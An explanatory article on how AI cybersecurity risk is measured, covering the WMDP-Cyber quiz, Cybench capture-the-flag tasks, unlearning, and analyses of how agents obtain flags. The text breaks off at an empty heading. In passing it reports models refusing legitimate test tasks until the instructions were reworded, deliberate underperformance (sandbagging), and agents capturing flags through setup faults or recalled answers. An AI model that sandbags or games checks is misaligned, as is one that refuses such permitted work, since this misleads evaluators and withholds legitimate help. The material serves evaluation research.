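# Cybersecurity knowledge quizzes and capture-the-flag tasks as measures of dangerous AI capability

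## What do a knowledge quiz and a capture-the-flag task each measure?

AI cybersecurity evaluations estimate how much a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could contribute to an attack on computer systems. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and university researchers run their own. Two kinds are publicly available. One is a multiple-choice quiz on what an attacker would need to know. The other is the capture-the-flag task, an exercise from hacking competitions in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string as proof.

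Both are hazard proxies, meaning tests that are safe to run and whose scores stand in for a danger that nobody can test directly. Evaluators rely on them because they cannot let a model attack a hospital's network to find out whether it could shut the network down, just as a laboratory cannot have a model help make a real pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example from biology. Researchers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a weapon with AI help, but they can check whether a model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the process. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for sophisticated cyberattacks, where a direct test would raise the same ethical and security objections.

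### The quiz

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark in March 2024, with parts on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so that models can be compared. The cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, which specialists wrote with the stages of a cyberattack in mind. A scoring program counts the letter the model rates as most probable (A, B, C or D) as its answer, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The model does not have to explain its answer, run a command or access another computer.

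The quiz is meant to measure hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and methods that would help someone cause serious harm. Because a file of sensitive questions and answers would itself be useful to an attacker, Li and colleagues instead collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the sensitive material. The word "proxy" in the benchmark's name refers to this substitution.

### The capture-the-flag task

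In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organisers plant a weakness in a program, website or device and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it. Participants who exploit the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof that the break-in worked. The first widely recognised CTF contest took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Universities, companies and governments now run them for teaching and sport. In some contests, each team defends its own systems while attacking the other teams' systems. In the "jeopardy" format, teams work through a list of separate challenges.

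Capture-the-flag challenges usually fall into a few categories. Web challenges involve faulty websites, and cryptography challenges involve badly built ciphers. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Forensics means recovering information from files or records. Exploitation, which competitors call "pwn", means taking control of a running program through a bug. Challenges that fit none of these categories are labeled "miscellaneous".

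In August 2024, Zhang, Perry and colleagues released *Cybench*, a set of 40 jeopardy challenges from four recent competitions, adapted so that a language model can attempt them. For each task, the model gets a description of the goal, some files and a practice system to attack. A computer runs the model's commands, and a program checks the result. The program scores the task 1 if the model produces the right flag and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt.

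### Agents, scaffolds and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text, so it has to work as an agent to attempt a CTF task. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says this confusion makes research on agents hard to reproduce, and uses a list of five ingredients: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises using tools and pursuing goals with little or no human oversight. Security tests need only a narrower definition, in which an agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands and reads their output.

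Zhang and colleagues describe each turn of the loop as three steps. In the "act" step, the model reads its memory and produces a response containing a command. In the "execute" step, the practice system runs the command, which changes the system's state, and returns the output. In the "update" step, the response and the output are added to the memory. The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches the turn limit.

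Only the "act" step involves the language model. Ordinary software does the rest, and the part that supplies the model's tools, memory and limits is called the scaffold. In the standard Cybench scaffold, the memory holds the opening instructions and the last three turns, so the agent loses anything it discovered earlier unless the model copied it into its running notes. Zhang and colleagues also tried other scaffolds, including one with web search, and found that an addition that helped one model could hinder another. A CTF result therefore measures the model and scaffold together. A quiz result depends on the wording of the prompt, but a quiz needs far less software around the model.

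In a security test, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching real systems. In computer security generally, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may reach. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, observe that AI researchers have stretched the word to cover simulators and supervised trials. They propose limiting it to controlled environments with explicit means of isolating the system under test, monitoring it, intervening and preserving the evidence. Cybench builds its sandbox from containers, which are closed-off compartments on a computer. The agent works in a container stocked with security tools and connects over a network to the vulnerable server, which runs in another container.

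Singh and colleagues count residual risk as a standard component of any sandbox. It covers whatever gets out despite the controls and any conditions the experiment failed to represent.

### Knowing, doing and agreeing

A coding mistake in a website's login page might let a visitor skip the check for a one-time passcode. Cybench contains a task of this type, on a practice server that exists only to be broken into. A model might recognise the flaw when someone shows it the code. It might also be able to use the flaw to enter the practice server and read the flag. It might still decline if a user asks it to break into a stranger's website with the same flaw.

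These are three separate facts about a model, and discussions of AI risk often confuse them. Recognising the flaw is knowledge. Getting into the practice server is capability, which means what a model can do when it is well equipped and tries. Declining to enter the stranger's website is refusal, which means turning down a request the model could have carried out. A model that could not have got in has not refused in this sense, even if it politely declines.

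| Quantity | In the login example | Four-choice quiz | CTF task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recognising the flaw | Measures it, on neighbouring topics | Requires it, but gives no separate score for it |
| Capability | Entering the practice server | Does not measure it | Measures it for one model in one scaffold |
| Refusal | Declining to enter a stranger's server | Does not measure it | Does not measure it, and counts a refusal as a failure |

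Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score on their benchmark probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They add that a model that has memorised a fact from its training data may do as well on a given question as one that understands the concept. In the login example, someone has already found the flaw and shown it to the model. An agent on the practice server has to find the flaw among a directory of files, write a request that exploits it, read the error message when the request fails, and try something else.

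It is harder to find a clear example of the reverse case, in which a model breaks in but cannot say what it is exploiting. Zhang and colleagues also split the login task into a series of short questions that lead up to the flag. In one run they describe, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o failed the question about which file contained the flaw but still obtained the flag. This looks like capability without knowledge, but the agent lacked that knowledge only until the next question, which named the file.

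Capability is harder to measure than knowledge because it depends on circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Capturing a flag is good evidence that the model can do the task, unless it recalled or looked up a published solution. Failing to capture one is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task. The task may have been too hard, but the scaffold may also have cut the attempt short, or the model may have declined to take part or underperformed on purpose. Vaccaro and colleagues list this deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the weaknesses of public safety benchmarks.

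Neither the quiz nor the capture-the-flag task reveals much about whether a model would refuse a harmful request. The quiz tests whether a model retains a piece of knowledge, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open whether the model would share that knowledge with somebody planning an attack. When Zhang and colleagues were developing Cybench, they found early on that models declined some tasks on ethical grounds. They added a line to the instructions describing the tasks as a legitimate security challenge, and report in their project summary that refusals were then rare. This is a sensible step for measuring what a model can do, but it means the results cannot show how the same model would respond to a request to attack a stranger.

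The commands that get past the faulty login are the same on the practice server and on the stranger's, so a model has to infer from the surrounding text whether the user has permission. It can err by helping an attacker or by refusing the site's own security staff. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are also often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are when they operate as chatbots. A refusal rate measured in a chat window may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves as an agent.

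Much of cybersecurity is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve protection or harm. A website's owner, for example, needs to understand a security flaw to repair it. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses before real attackers do, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that solves CTF tasks is in effect an automated penetration tester. Li and colleagues consider most cybersecurity knowledge useful to both attackers and defenders. A high score on a knowledge quiz or a CTF task therefore indicates usefulness as well as danger.

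### What makes a proxy a good one

A hazard proxy has to pass two tests. Does its score track the danger? And can researchers publish it without adding to the danger?

Much of the case that current proxies track dangerous capability rests on judgement. Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen CTF challenges are effective proxies for real hacking, and they included some that involve publicly catalogued flaws in real software. They also concede that a CTF challenge typically exercises a single skill in isolation, while a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses together. Li and colleagues compared two sets of quiz questions, but only in biology. They had withheld 122 questions as too sensitive to release, and two models scored about as well on those as on the public ones. This supports using the public quiz as a substitute for a more sensitive one, but the comparison did not test whether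 models that answer the questions well can also cause harm.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more systematic method. Researchers would describe tasks along a common set of dimensions, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and then check whether scores on a proxy predict performance on other tasks within a chosen range of similarity. As an example of a passing mark, they suggest that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on data not used to fit the prediction. This is a modest bar, since a proxy could pass while leaving most of the variation unexplained. Researchers would also still have to infer performance on the harmful task from performance on similar tasks, because nobody can run the harmful one.

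The second problem they raise with tracking is that misuse involves a person. Their preferred measure is the performance of people working with a model divided by the performance of people working without it. Estimating it requires testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. WMDP-Cyber and Cybench test only the model alone. That may be enough for an agent that can carry out an attack unaided, but assessing a model that mainly advises depends mostly on the two missing conditions.

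Publishing these tests can create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Li and colleagues thought that a public set of truly sensitive questions would help attackers, but also that the private tests then in use at AI companies were holding back research on how to reduce the risk. They therefore published questions that approximate the sensitive ones. Zhang and colleagues released their tasks and their agent in full, after weighing the chance that doing so would speed up the development of better attack tools. Some other researchers working on hacking agents have withheld their details.

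A proxy should be both realistic and safe to publish, but these requirements conflict. The most faithful test of whether a model could break into a particular hospital would use an exact copy of its network, but publishing that copy would reveal the network's weaknesses to everyone. A quiz on general principles reveals very little, but answering it is also very different from breaking in. A CTF organiser can ease the conflict by planting a realistic flaw in a server that nobody depends on. It is much harder to make a practice version of a pathogen that is both realistic and harmless.

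## How was WMDP-Cyber built, and what does a score on it show?

Li and colleagues started from a threat model, a description of what an attacker does and where an AI system might help. Their cybersecurity threat model divides an attack into four stages, drawing on models published by the defence company Lockheed Martin and the US research organisation MITRE. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target. In weaponization and vulnerability discovery, the attacker finds a flaw and writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. In exploitation, the attacker launches that code against the target. Post-exploitation covers what the attacker does once inside, mainly keeping control of the machine without alerting anyone.

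Academics and technical consultants wrote questions based on this threat model, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The full benchmark, including biology and chemistry, cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 per question in the current version.

Most of the cyber questions concern weaponization and vulnerability discovery, which Li and colleagues describe as often the hardest part of an attack. Finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing a working exploit takes a lot of skill and sometimes years, but once someone packages the exploit as a ready-made tool, people with much less skill can use it. Li and colleagues also expected language models to be especially useful at this stage because the models are good at processing large amounts of unstructured data.

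### Testing the middle of three hazard levels

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. In cybersecurity, the lowest level is general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level covers precursors to vulnerability research, such as reverse engineering. The highest level is the ability to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. WMDP-Cyber tests only the middle level, and Li and colleagues use the result to estimate the hazard at the highest level.

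This works only if people who lack the middle level of knowledge also lack the highest. Li and colleagues give the example of a cyberweapon, which needs a payload to do the damage, a trigger to set it off and a way to infect the target. A model that knows nothing about these components can't help much with the weapon. Some components also have innocent uses, so the authors wrote questions about those used mainly for attacks.

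The middle level is hard to separate from the lowest one in cybersecurity. The current version has 271 questions in a category called "background knowledge", which belongs to none of the four attack stages. Another 298 involve interpreting network packets (the small units in which data travel between computers), which network administrators also do to find faults. A model can therefore earn a good part of its score on material that any competent defender would know.

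### Two versions of the question set

Published figures for the size of WMDP-Cyber differ because the project changed the questions seven weeks after releasing them. The original set had 2,225 questions, and the current set has 1,987. About 65% of the original questions were on weaponization and vulnerability discovery, and only 21 were on reconnaissance.

| Category | Original, March 2024 | Since April 2024 |
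|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 295 | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | 21 | 20 |
| Weaponization: assembly review | 410 | 283 |
| Weaponization: function review | 380 | 300 |
| Weaponization: packet dissection | 300 | 298 |
| Weaponization: other | 365 | 361 |
| Exploitation | 272 | 272 |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 182 |
| Total | 2,225 | 1,987 |

The figure of 283 for assembly review comes from subtracting the other categories from the total. Assembly is a human-readable form of a processor's instructions, and reverse engineers read it when they don't have the source code.

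The version in use is the smaller one, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. It has 3,668 questions: 1,987 in cybersecurity, 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit where several of the authors worked, hosts the questions on the website Hugging Face. Its *WMDP Benchmark* collection lists a file of about 3,670 rows, last updated on 27 April 2024. Anyone who has downloaded the file since then has the 1,987 cyber questions.

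In release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the team explains that some questions had formatting and character-encoding faults. It also removed some cyber questions because their length made it awkward to run the test in fixed-size batches. Of the 238 cyber questions removed, 207 came from the assembly and function categories, presumably because those contain the most code. The cuts included some of the longest code-reading exercises, which are probably the closest a quiz gets to real vulnerability research.

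In the same update, the team dropped some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. It didn't give that reason for dropping any cyber question, so the release notes contain no evidence that anyone rechecked whether each cyber question was hazardous enough to include.

On 8 March 2024, days after the release, the team corrected a problem with how WMDP-Cyber shuffled the answer options. Shuffling matters because language models can favour one letter over the others. If the right answer is B more often than it should be, a model that favours B scores higher without knowing more. The team described the change as slight and did not say how much it affected scores.

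### How a program reads off the answer

Every prompt consists of a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a named subject, the question itself, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The sample prompt that Li and colleagues print contains a biology question about which of four mutations often appears when a laboratory grows a particular virus in cells. Many of the cyber questions require the model to interpret material, such as code or the contents of a file, rather than recall facts.

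The scoring program takes the model's most probable answer letter, without having the model write a reply. Suppose a model gives A 31%, B 29%, C 22% and D 18%. The program records A, as it would if the model had given A 97%. The method needs little computation and no human marker, but the score does not reflect how much probability the model gave its top answer.

This scoring method also gives the model no chance to work through a question before answering. A person asked what forty lines of assembly do would trace them one at a time, but the model has to choose a letter immediately. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Results from a test that lets them do so are not comparable with those from 2024, even if the questions are the same.

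### What models scored in 2024

Li and colleagues tested three openly available models on the cyber questions. Zephyr-7B scored 44.0%, Yi-34B 49.7% and Mixtral-8x7B 52.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4, which they included as an upper bound, scored 55.3%. All four models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model that knew nothing would get about 25%. A standard correction removes the guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives:

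k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

For Zephyr-7B this is (0.440 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.25. A model would score about the same if it reliably answered a quarter of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest. For GPT-4 the figure is 0.40.

| Model | Accuracy | Corrected for chance | Accuracy after unlearning | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 25% | 28.2% | 4% |
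| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 33% | 29.0% | 5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 36% | 30.8% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 55.3% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or guesses at random among all four options. But a model may be able to rule out two options and then guess between the other two. If it did this on every question, it would score 50%, and its corrected score would be one third, although it couldn't identify any answer without guessing. The corrected score is still a better guide than the raw one to how far a model's knowledge is above zero.

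The same models did much better in biology, where GPT-4 scored 82.2%. The WMDP paper warns that memorised facts may be over-represented in the biology questions, since many came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Memorising papers helps less with unfamiliar code. But nobody matched the two parts for difficulty, so the gap does not show that GPT-4 was more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity.

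### Unlearning, and what it costs

The right-hand columns of the table reflect the benchmark's other purpose, which is to give researchers a public way to test unlearning methods. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues' own method, RMU, continues a model's training with two goals. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) towards a fixed random direction and makes them larger, so that later stages of the model can't use them. On ordinary text, it penalises any difference from the original model's activations. Li and colleagues collected the hazardous cyber text by searching the code-sharing site GitHub and having another language model pick out passages with detailed offensive content. They used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text.

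RMU lowered the WMDP-Cyber scores of all three open models to near the guessing rate. It did little harm to their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, for example, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Scores fell far more on MMLU's computer security section, which covers ordinary security at a roughly introductory level. Zephyr-7B fell from 65% to 45%, Yi-34B from 84% to 46% and Mixtral-8x7B from 80% to 58%. After correction for chance, Yi-34B's score fell from about 79% to 28%. The authors had meant to preserve this knowledge, which belongs to the lowest hazard level. They attribute the loss partly to the Wikipedia text, which gave RMU no examples of harmless security knowledge to protect. They had assembled some technical text for that purpose but found that RMU worked better without it.

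For this reason, Li and colleagues consider the biology part a more useful target for unlearning than the cyber part. Defenders can do without the history of bioweapons programmes, but they need most of what an attacker knows about software. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the general public and keep the original for approved users such as security professionals.

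It is also doubtful that RMU removes the knowledge. The authors trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the altered models' internal activations, and it did only slightly better than chance, which supports the method. But RMU changes only three layers of the network, and the authors concede that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. When they applied an earlier version of the method to a related model and then trained that model further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered.

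Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, make the same criticism of methods that alter a model's weights. They instead leave the model unchanged and add written rules, derived from the material it should forget, about which topics to refuse. They still call this unlearning, and they report WMDP-Cyber results of 0.943 for Qwen3-14B and 0.971 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These figures are the share of questions the system refused, not the share the models could answer, so they can't be compared with GPT-4's 55.3%. Because recent WMDP-Cyber figures may measure either quantity, it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

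### Does the score measure anything beyond general ability?

More capable models tend to know more about every subject. If WMDP-Cyber scores simply rise with general ability, the quiz adds little to a general knowledge test, and a high score may only mean that the model is capable overall.

The 2024 figures give some support to this worry. The four unaltered models rank almost the same on WMDP-Cyber as on MMLU. GPT-4 is first and Zephyr-7B is last on both, while Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B swap places. The two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.92. Four models are far too few to settle the matter, but this is the pattern one would expect if WMDP-Cyber mainly measured general ability.

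The unlearning results, however, suggest that WMDP-Cyber measures something more specific than general ability. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B scored nearly 16 points lower on WMDP-Cyber and only one point lower on MMLU. But RMU specifically targeted security text, and it also removed introductory security knowledge, so the quiz may measure security knowledge in general, not just the hazardous part.

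General ability also complicates claims about safety, because a developer can lower a model's WMDP-Cyber score by making the model worse at everything. When Li and colleagues tried an older unlearning method, LLMU, on Zephyr-7B, the model lost much of its general ability without becoming much safer: its cyber score fell from 44.0% to 39.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and its score on a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00. A fall in the WMDP-Cyber score is therefore hard to interpret without a general score next to it.

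### Can a model guess from the options?

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly from patterns in the options alone. The right answer is sometimes longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones, or two options are so similar that one of them is probably correct. The usual check is to show the model the options without the question. If it still scores above 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, the excess comes from such patterns.

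A shortcut would make the corrected scores overstate what a model knows, because the formula treats 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could score 35% on WMDP-Cyber from the answer options alone. Zephyr-7B's 44.0% would then correspond to knowing about 14% of the answers instead of 25%.

The unlearning results contain a small hint of something like this. With 1,987 questions, a model choosing letters at random would score within about two points of 25% about 95% of the time. The three unlearned models scored between 28.2% and 30.8%, which is too high to attribute to chance. They may have kept some knowledge, used clues in the options, or favoured a letter that happened to be right slightly more often. These scores can't distinguish between the explanations, but an options-only test on the same models would help.

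### What low and high scores support

Li and colleagues are right not to take a high score as proof of danger. They should be more careful about reading a low score as a sign of missing knowledge, because a model can score low for other reasons. The unlearning experiments showed that knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers can come back with further training. Li and colleagues say that restoring it is trivial in a model that anyone can download, and they do not claim that their method protects such models. Requiring a model to answer immediately with a letter may also hide what it could work out if it had time.

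Even if a model really lacks the knowledge the quiz tests, that may not matter much once it works as an agent. It can read a tool's manual, and if it can't understand a piece of code by reading it, it can run the code and observe what happens. The quiz allows no reference material or computer, but few attackers would use a model that way.

The total score also barely reflects skill at reconnaissance, which only 20 questions test. A model that guessed on all 20 but answered everything else correctly would still score about 99%. The score mostly measures how well a model reads code and data and knows common security tools. The questions have also stayed the same since April 2024, while attackers' methods and the software they target have changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of questions cannot keep up with new threats, and that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense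 of safety after unlearning.

The largest gap is in validation. Li and colleagues present it as an experimental finding that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but their experiment was a comparison with withheld biology questions, and they did not repeat it for cybersecurity. They had less reason to withhold cyber questions, since most of the experts' concerns about sensitive content were about biology and chemistry. For cybersecurity, the inference from the middle hazard level to the highest therefore rests on the threat model and the question writers' judgement.

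The successful check in biology doesn't fill this gap, because a model could answer both the published and the withheld questions by recalling similar facts. In cybersecurity, the highest hazard level is an ability to attack infrastructure, which takes a lot of trial and error on a particular system. A similar check could use private questions about such attacks, but it would show only that scores on one quiz predict scores on another.

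Li and colleagues suggest using the score to flag models above some threshold for fuller evaluation, such as testing by human experts who try to get dangerous help from them. The evidence supports this use better than it supports clearing a model because it scored low. But if the score mostly follows general ability, nearly every strong new model will cross the threshold, and evaluators will have to rely on the fuller evaluation to identify the dangerous ones.

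## How does a Cybench task work, and what does a captured flag show?

Cybench is one of the most widely used public sets of executable tasks, in which a program runs the model's commands and checks the result. The top model in the original 2024 study scored 17.5%, and by 2026 a model had scored 100%. But researchers who read agents' logs in 2026 found that some captured flags did not come from a break-in.

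### The forty tasks

Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from four competitions that ran between 2022 and 2024.

| Competition | Organiser | Teams | Tasks in Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | Company | 4,493 | 17 |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | CTF group | 981 | 12 |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | CTF group | 831 | 9 |
| HKCert | Government body | Over 500 | 2 |

Of the 40 tasks, 16 are cryptography, eight involve websites, six are reverse engineering, four are forensics and four are miscellaneous. Only two involve taking control of a running program. A model that solved every cryptography task and nothing else would therefore score 40%.

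The agent can read and run some of a task's starter files in its own container, while others run on the task server. When the agent gets a copy of the server's source code, that copy contains a dummy flag, so reading the files is not enough to solve the task. The automatic checker counts a task as solved if the agent submits the right flag or if the flag appears in the output of any command the agent runs.

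Old CTF challenges often stop working, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each task and had a program run it to confirm the task was still solvable. They also chose competitions partly for the quality of their write-ups, the published explanations of how to solve a challenge. This made the tasks easier to check, but it also means solutions to most of them were public before Cybench existed.

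The tasks are much smaller than real targets. A typical one has a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, while a real system can have thousands of files. The agent also knows there is a weakness to find, because someone put it there for the competition. A real attacker may search for days without knowing whether a usable flaw exists.

### An attempt at MOTP, turn by turn

Zhang and colleagues use the faulty login page as their worked example. The task is called MOTP, for "multiple one-time password", because the site asks for a username, a password and three one-time passcodes. Besides the bug in the passcode check, the site has a second weakness because its source files contain a working username and password. The agent receives the address of the server, a list of eight files and instructions on how to format its replies.

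The Cybench paper includes part of an attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The agent had spent its first turns reading files and was ready to try the website. Its next turn went as follows:

1. **Act.** The scaffold sent the model its memory. The model replied with a reflection on the last output, a plan, a thought about the next step, a log of its earlier commands and one new command. The reflection noted that the files gave away the administrator's password and that the site would show the flag to anyone who passed every check. The new command requested the site's home page.
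2. **Execute.** The agent's container ran the command, which sent the request over the network to the task server. Whatever came back was the turn's observation.
3. **Update.** The scaffold added the reply and the observation to the memory and dropped the oldest turn.

The agent in the log went wrong when it marked the file-reading part of its plan as complete after opening four of the eight files. It had not opened the one with the passcode bug. None of the eight models in the study captured this flag without help.

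### Three scores for the same task

Many attempts get partway before failing, so Zhang and colleagues also give every Cybench task a set of subtasks, which are short questions like those for the login page. MOTP has five, in which the agent must identify the file that contains the credentials, the file that contains the bug, the faulty part of the code, the kind of input that gets past the check and, finally, the flag. For each subtask, the agent gets up to five turns and one answer.

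GPT-4o missed only the second question, as mentioned earlier. Its results on MOTP were:

| Metric | What it counts | GPT-4o on MOTP |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided performance | The flag, with no subtasks | 0 |
| Subtask-guided performance | The final question only, after working through the others | 1 |
| Subtask performance | The share of all questions answered correctly | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Whether GPT-4o "solved" MOTP therefore depends on the metric. The subtask questions give the agent hints, but they also give it more turns. It has up to 25 with five subtasks, compared with 15 in the unguided version, so the hints may not explain the whole difference between the scores of 0 and 1.

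Guidance did not help every model. Across all 40 tasks, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% unguided to 17.5% guided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. A Cybench score given without a named metric usually means unguided performance, and "score" has that meaning in the rest of this section.

### First solve time as a measure of difficulty

Competition organisers usually give harder challenges more points. But they set the points before any team has tried the challenge, and points can't be compared directly across competitions. NYU CTF Bench, another public set of tasks, comes from a student-run contest. Zhang and colleagues judged one of its tasks rated among the hardest to be about as difficult as a Cybench task that the fastest human team solved in 45 minutes. The hardest Cybench task took the fastest team more than a day.

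For this reason, Cybench rates difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve the task in its original competition. Teams have a reason to hurry, since being first brings extra points, prizes or prestige. First solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

In 2024 this scale predicted the agents' results well. Eleven tasks had first solve times of 11 minutes or less, and eight of those were solved unguided by at least one model. No model solved any of the other 29.

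The individual times are less exact than they look, because Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct them from what each competition had left online. For SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF, they used automatic announcements of each first solve. For HackTheBox, they took the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, so a faster solve by any other team would not appear in the data.

The time for MOTP is an informed guess. The organisers announced that four teams had solved it 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. They had released a second wave of challenges after four hours and rated MOTP as easy, so Zhang and colleagues assumed that it was in the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first wave, the time would be more than five times as long.

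First solve times are hard to compare between competitions. The fastest of 4,493 teams will probably be quicker than the fastest of 831 on the same challenge. The clock usually starts when the organisers release a challenge, so the time includes any minutes the team spent on something else first. First solve time is a good way to put tasks in rough order of difficulty, but it does not measure how much work a task takes.

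### From 17.5% to saturation

The 2024 scores are now only of historical interest. Each model had one attempt at each of the 40 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven (17.5%), GPT-4o solved five (12.5%), and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview solved four each.

The scores depended on the setup. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a more flexible terminal, the best-of-three score rose from 17.5% to 20.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 17.5% to 10.0% for GPT-4o, which kept breaking one of the terminal's formatting rules. Later that year, the US and UK government AI safety institutes tested a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different scaffold and 100 turns. It averaged 26.5% and solved a task whose first solve time was 75 minutes.

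In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had captured the flag in all ten trials on every task Anthropic ran. The result appears in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release. The card shows the scores of three earlier models only in a chart. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, gives the charted scores as 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, with 30 trials per task.

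Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks and says infrastructure constraints prevented it from running the rest. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all five missing tasks, it would have scored 87.5%. Anthropic also corrected its grading, which had wrongly marked some successful attempts as failures, so the figures in the card may differ from those it published earlier.

This is saturation, the point at which top models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Anthropic writes that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect scores on Cybench, but on CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview 0.83.

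A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level. In 2024, a low Cybench score gave some weak reassurance about a model. A perfect score in 2026 gives no reassurance and does not show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

### Does a flag prove an exploit?

The checker confirms that the agent found the right string, but not how. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues inspected the runs and found two shortcuts, which they fixed. In an early version, the agent shared an environment with the task server and opened the server directly. In another case, it found a copy of the flag that the setup process had left in a cache. They also describe a broken CTF task in OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, where the model got the flag through a fault in the test infrastructure.

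Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, checked for this in 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. They built a tool, CTF-Abacus, that uses the log of an attempt to identify where the flag came from. The models were GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2.

CTF-Abacus first puts every command and its output in order and labels each step with a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness. It then looks for the first step that really exploits the target and for the first place the flag appears. The order of these two events decides the verdict:

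- In a **genuine solve**, the flag comes from the target after the agent has exploited it.
- In an **undemonstrated exploit**, the flag comes from the target, but the log contains no exploit before it. The flag may have been lying in a readable file.
- A **looked-up** flag comes from an outside source, such as a write-up.
- An **agent-reasoning** flag appears only in the model's own text, without any command having produced it.

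The last category includes both flags the model worked out and flags it remembered, so human reviewers checked all 127 cases. They found that the model had reasoned its way to the flag in 115 and recalled it from training in nine. One flag had leaked from the context of the run, one was a lucky guess, and one case remained unclear.

An executed attack supported 72.9% of the 1,056 recovered flags in Milner and colleagues' data, and reasoning that the reviewers accepted supported another 10.9%. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. The share supported by an executed attack ranged from 62% to 87% across the benchmarks.

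The stricter figure is somewhat unfair to the models, because breaking a simple cipher on paper solves the challenge just as much as writing a program to do it. If solutions reached by reasoning count, about 84% of the flags were earned.

Milner and colleagues attribute 151 of the unsupported flags to direct exposure, meaning that the agent could read the flag without an attack, and only 17 to the agent recalling the flag or getting it from outside sources. Most of these flags therefore point to faults in the challenge or its setup.

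### How far to trust the verdicts

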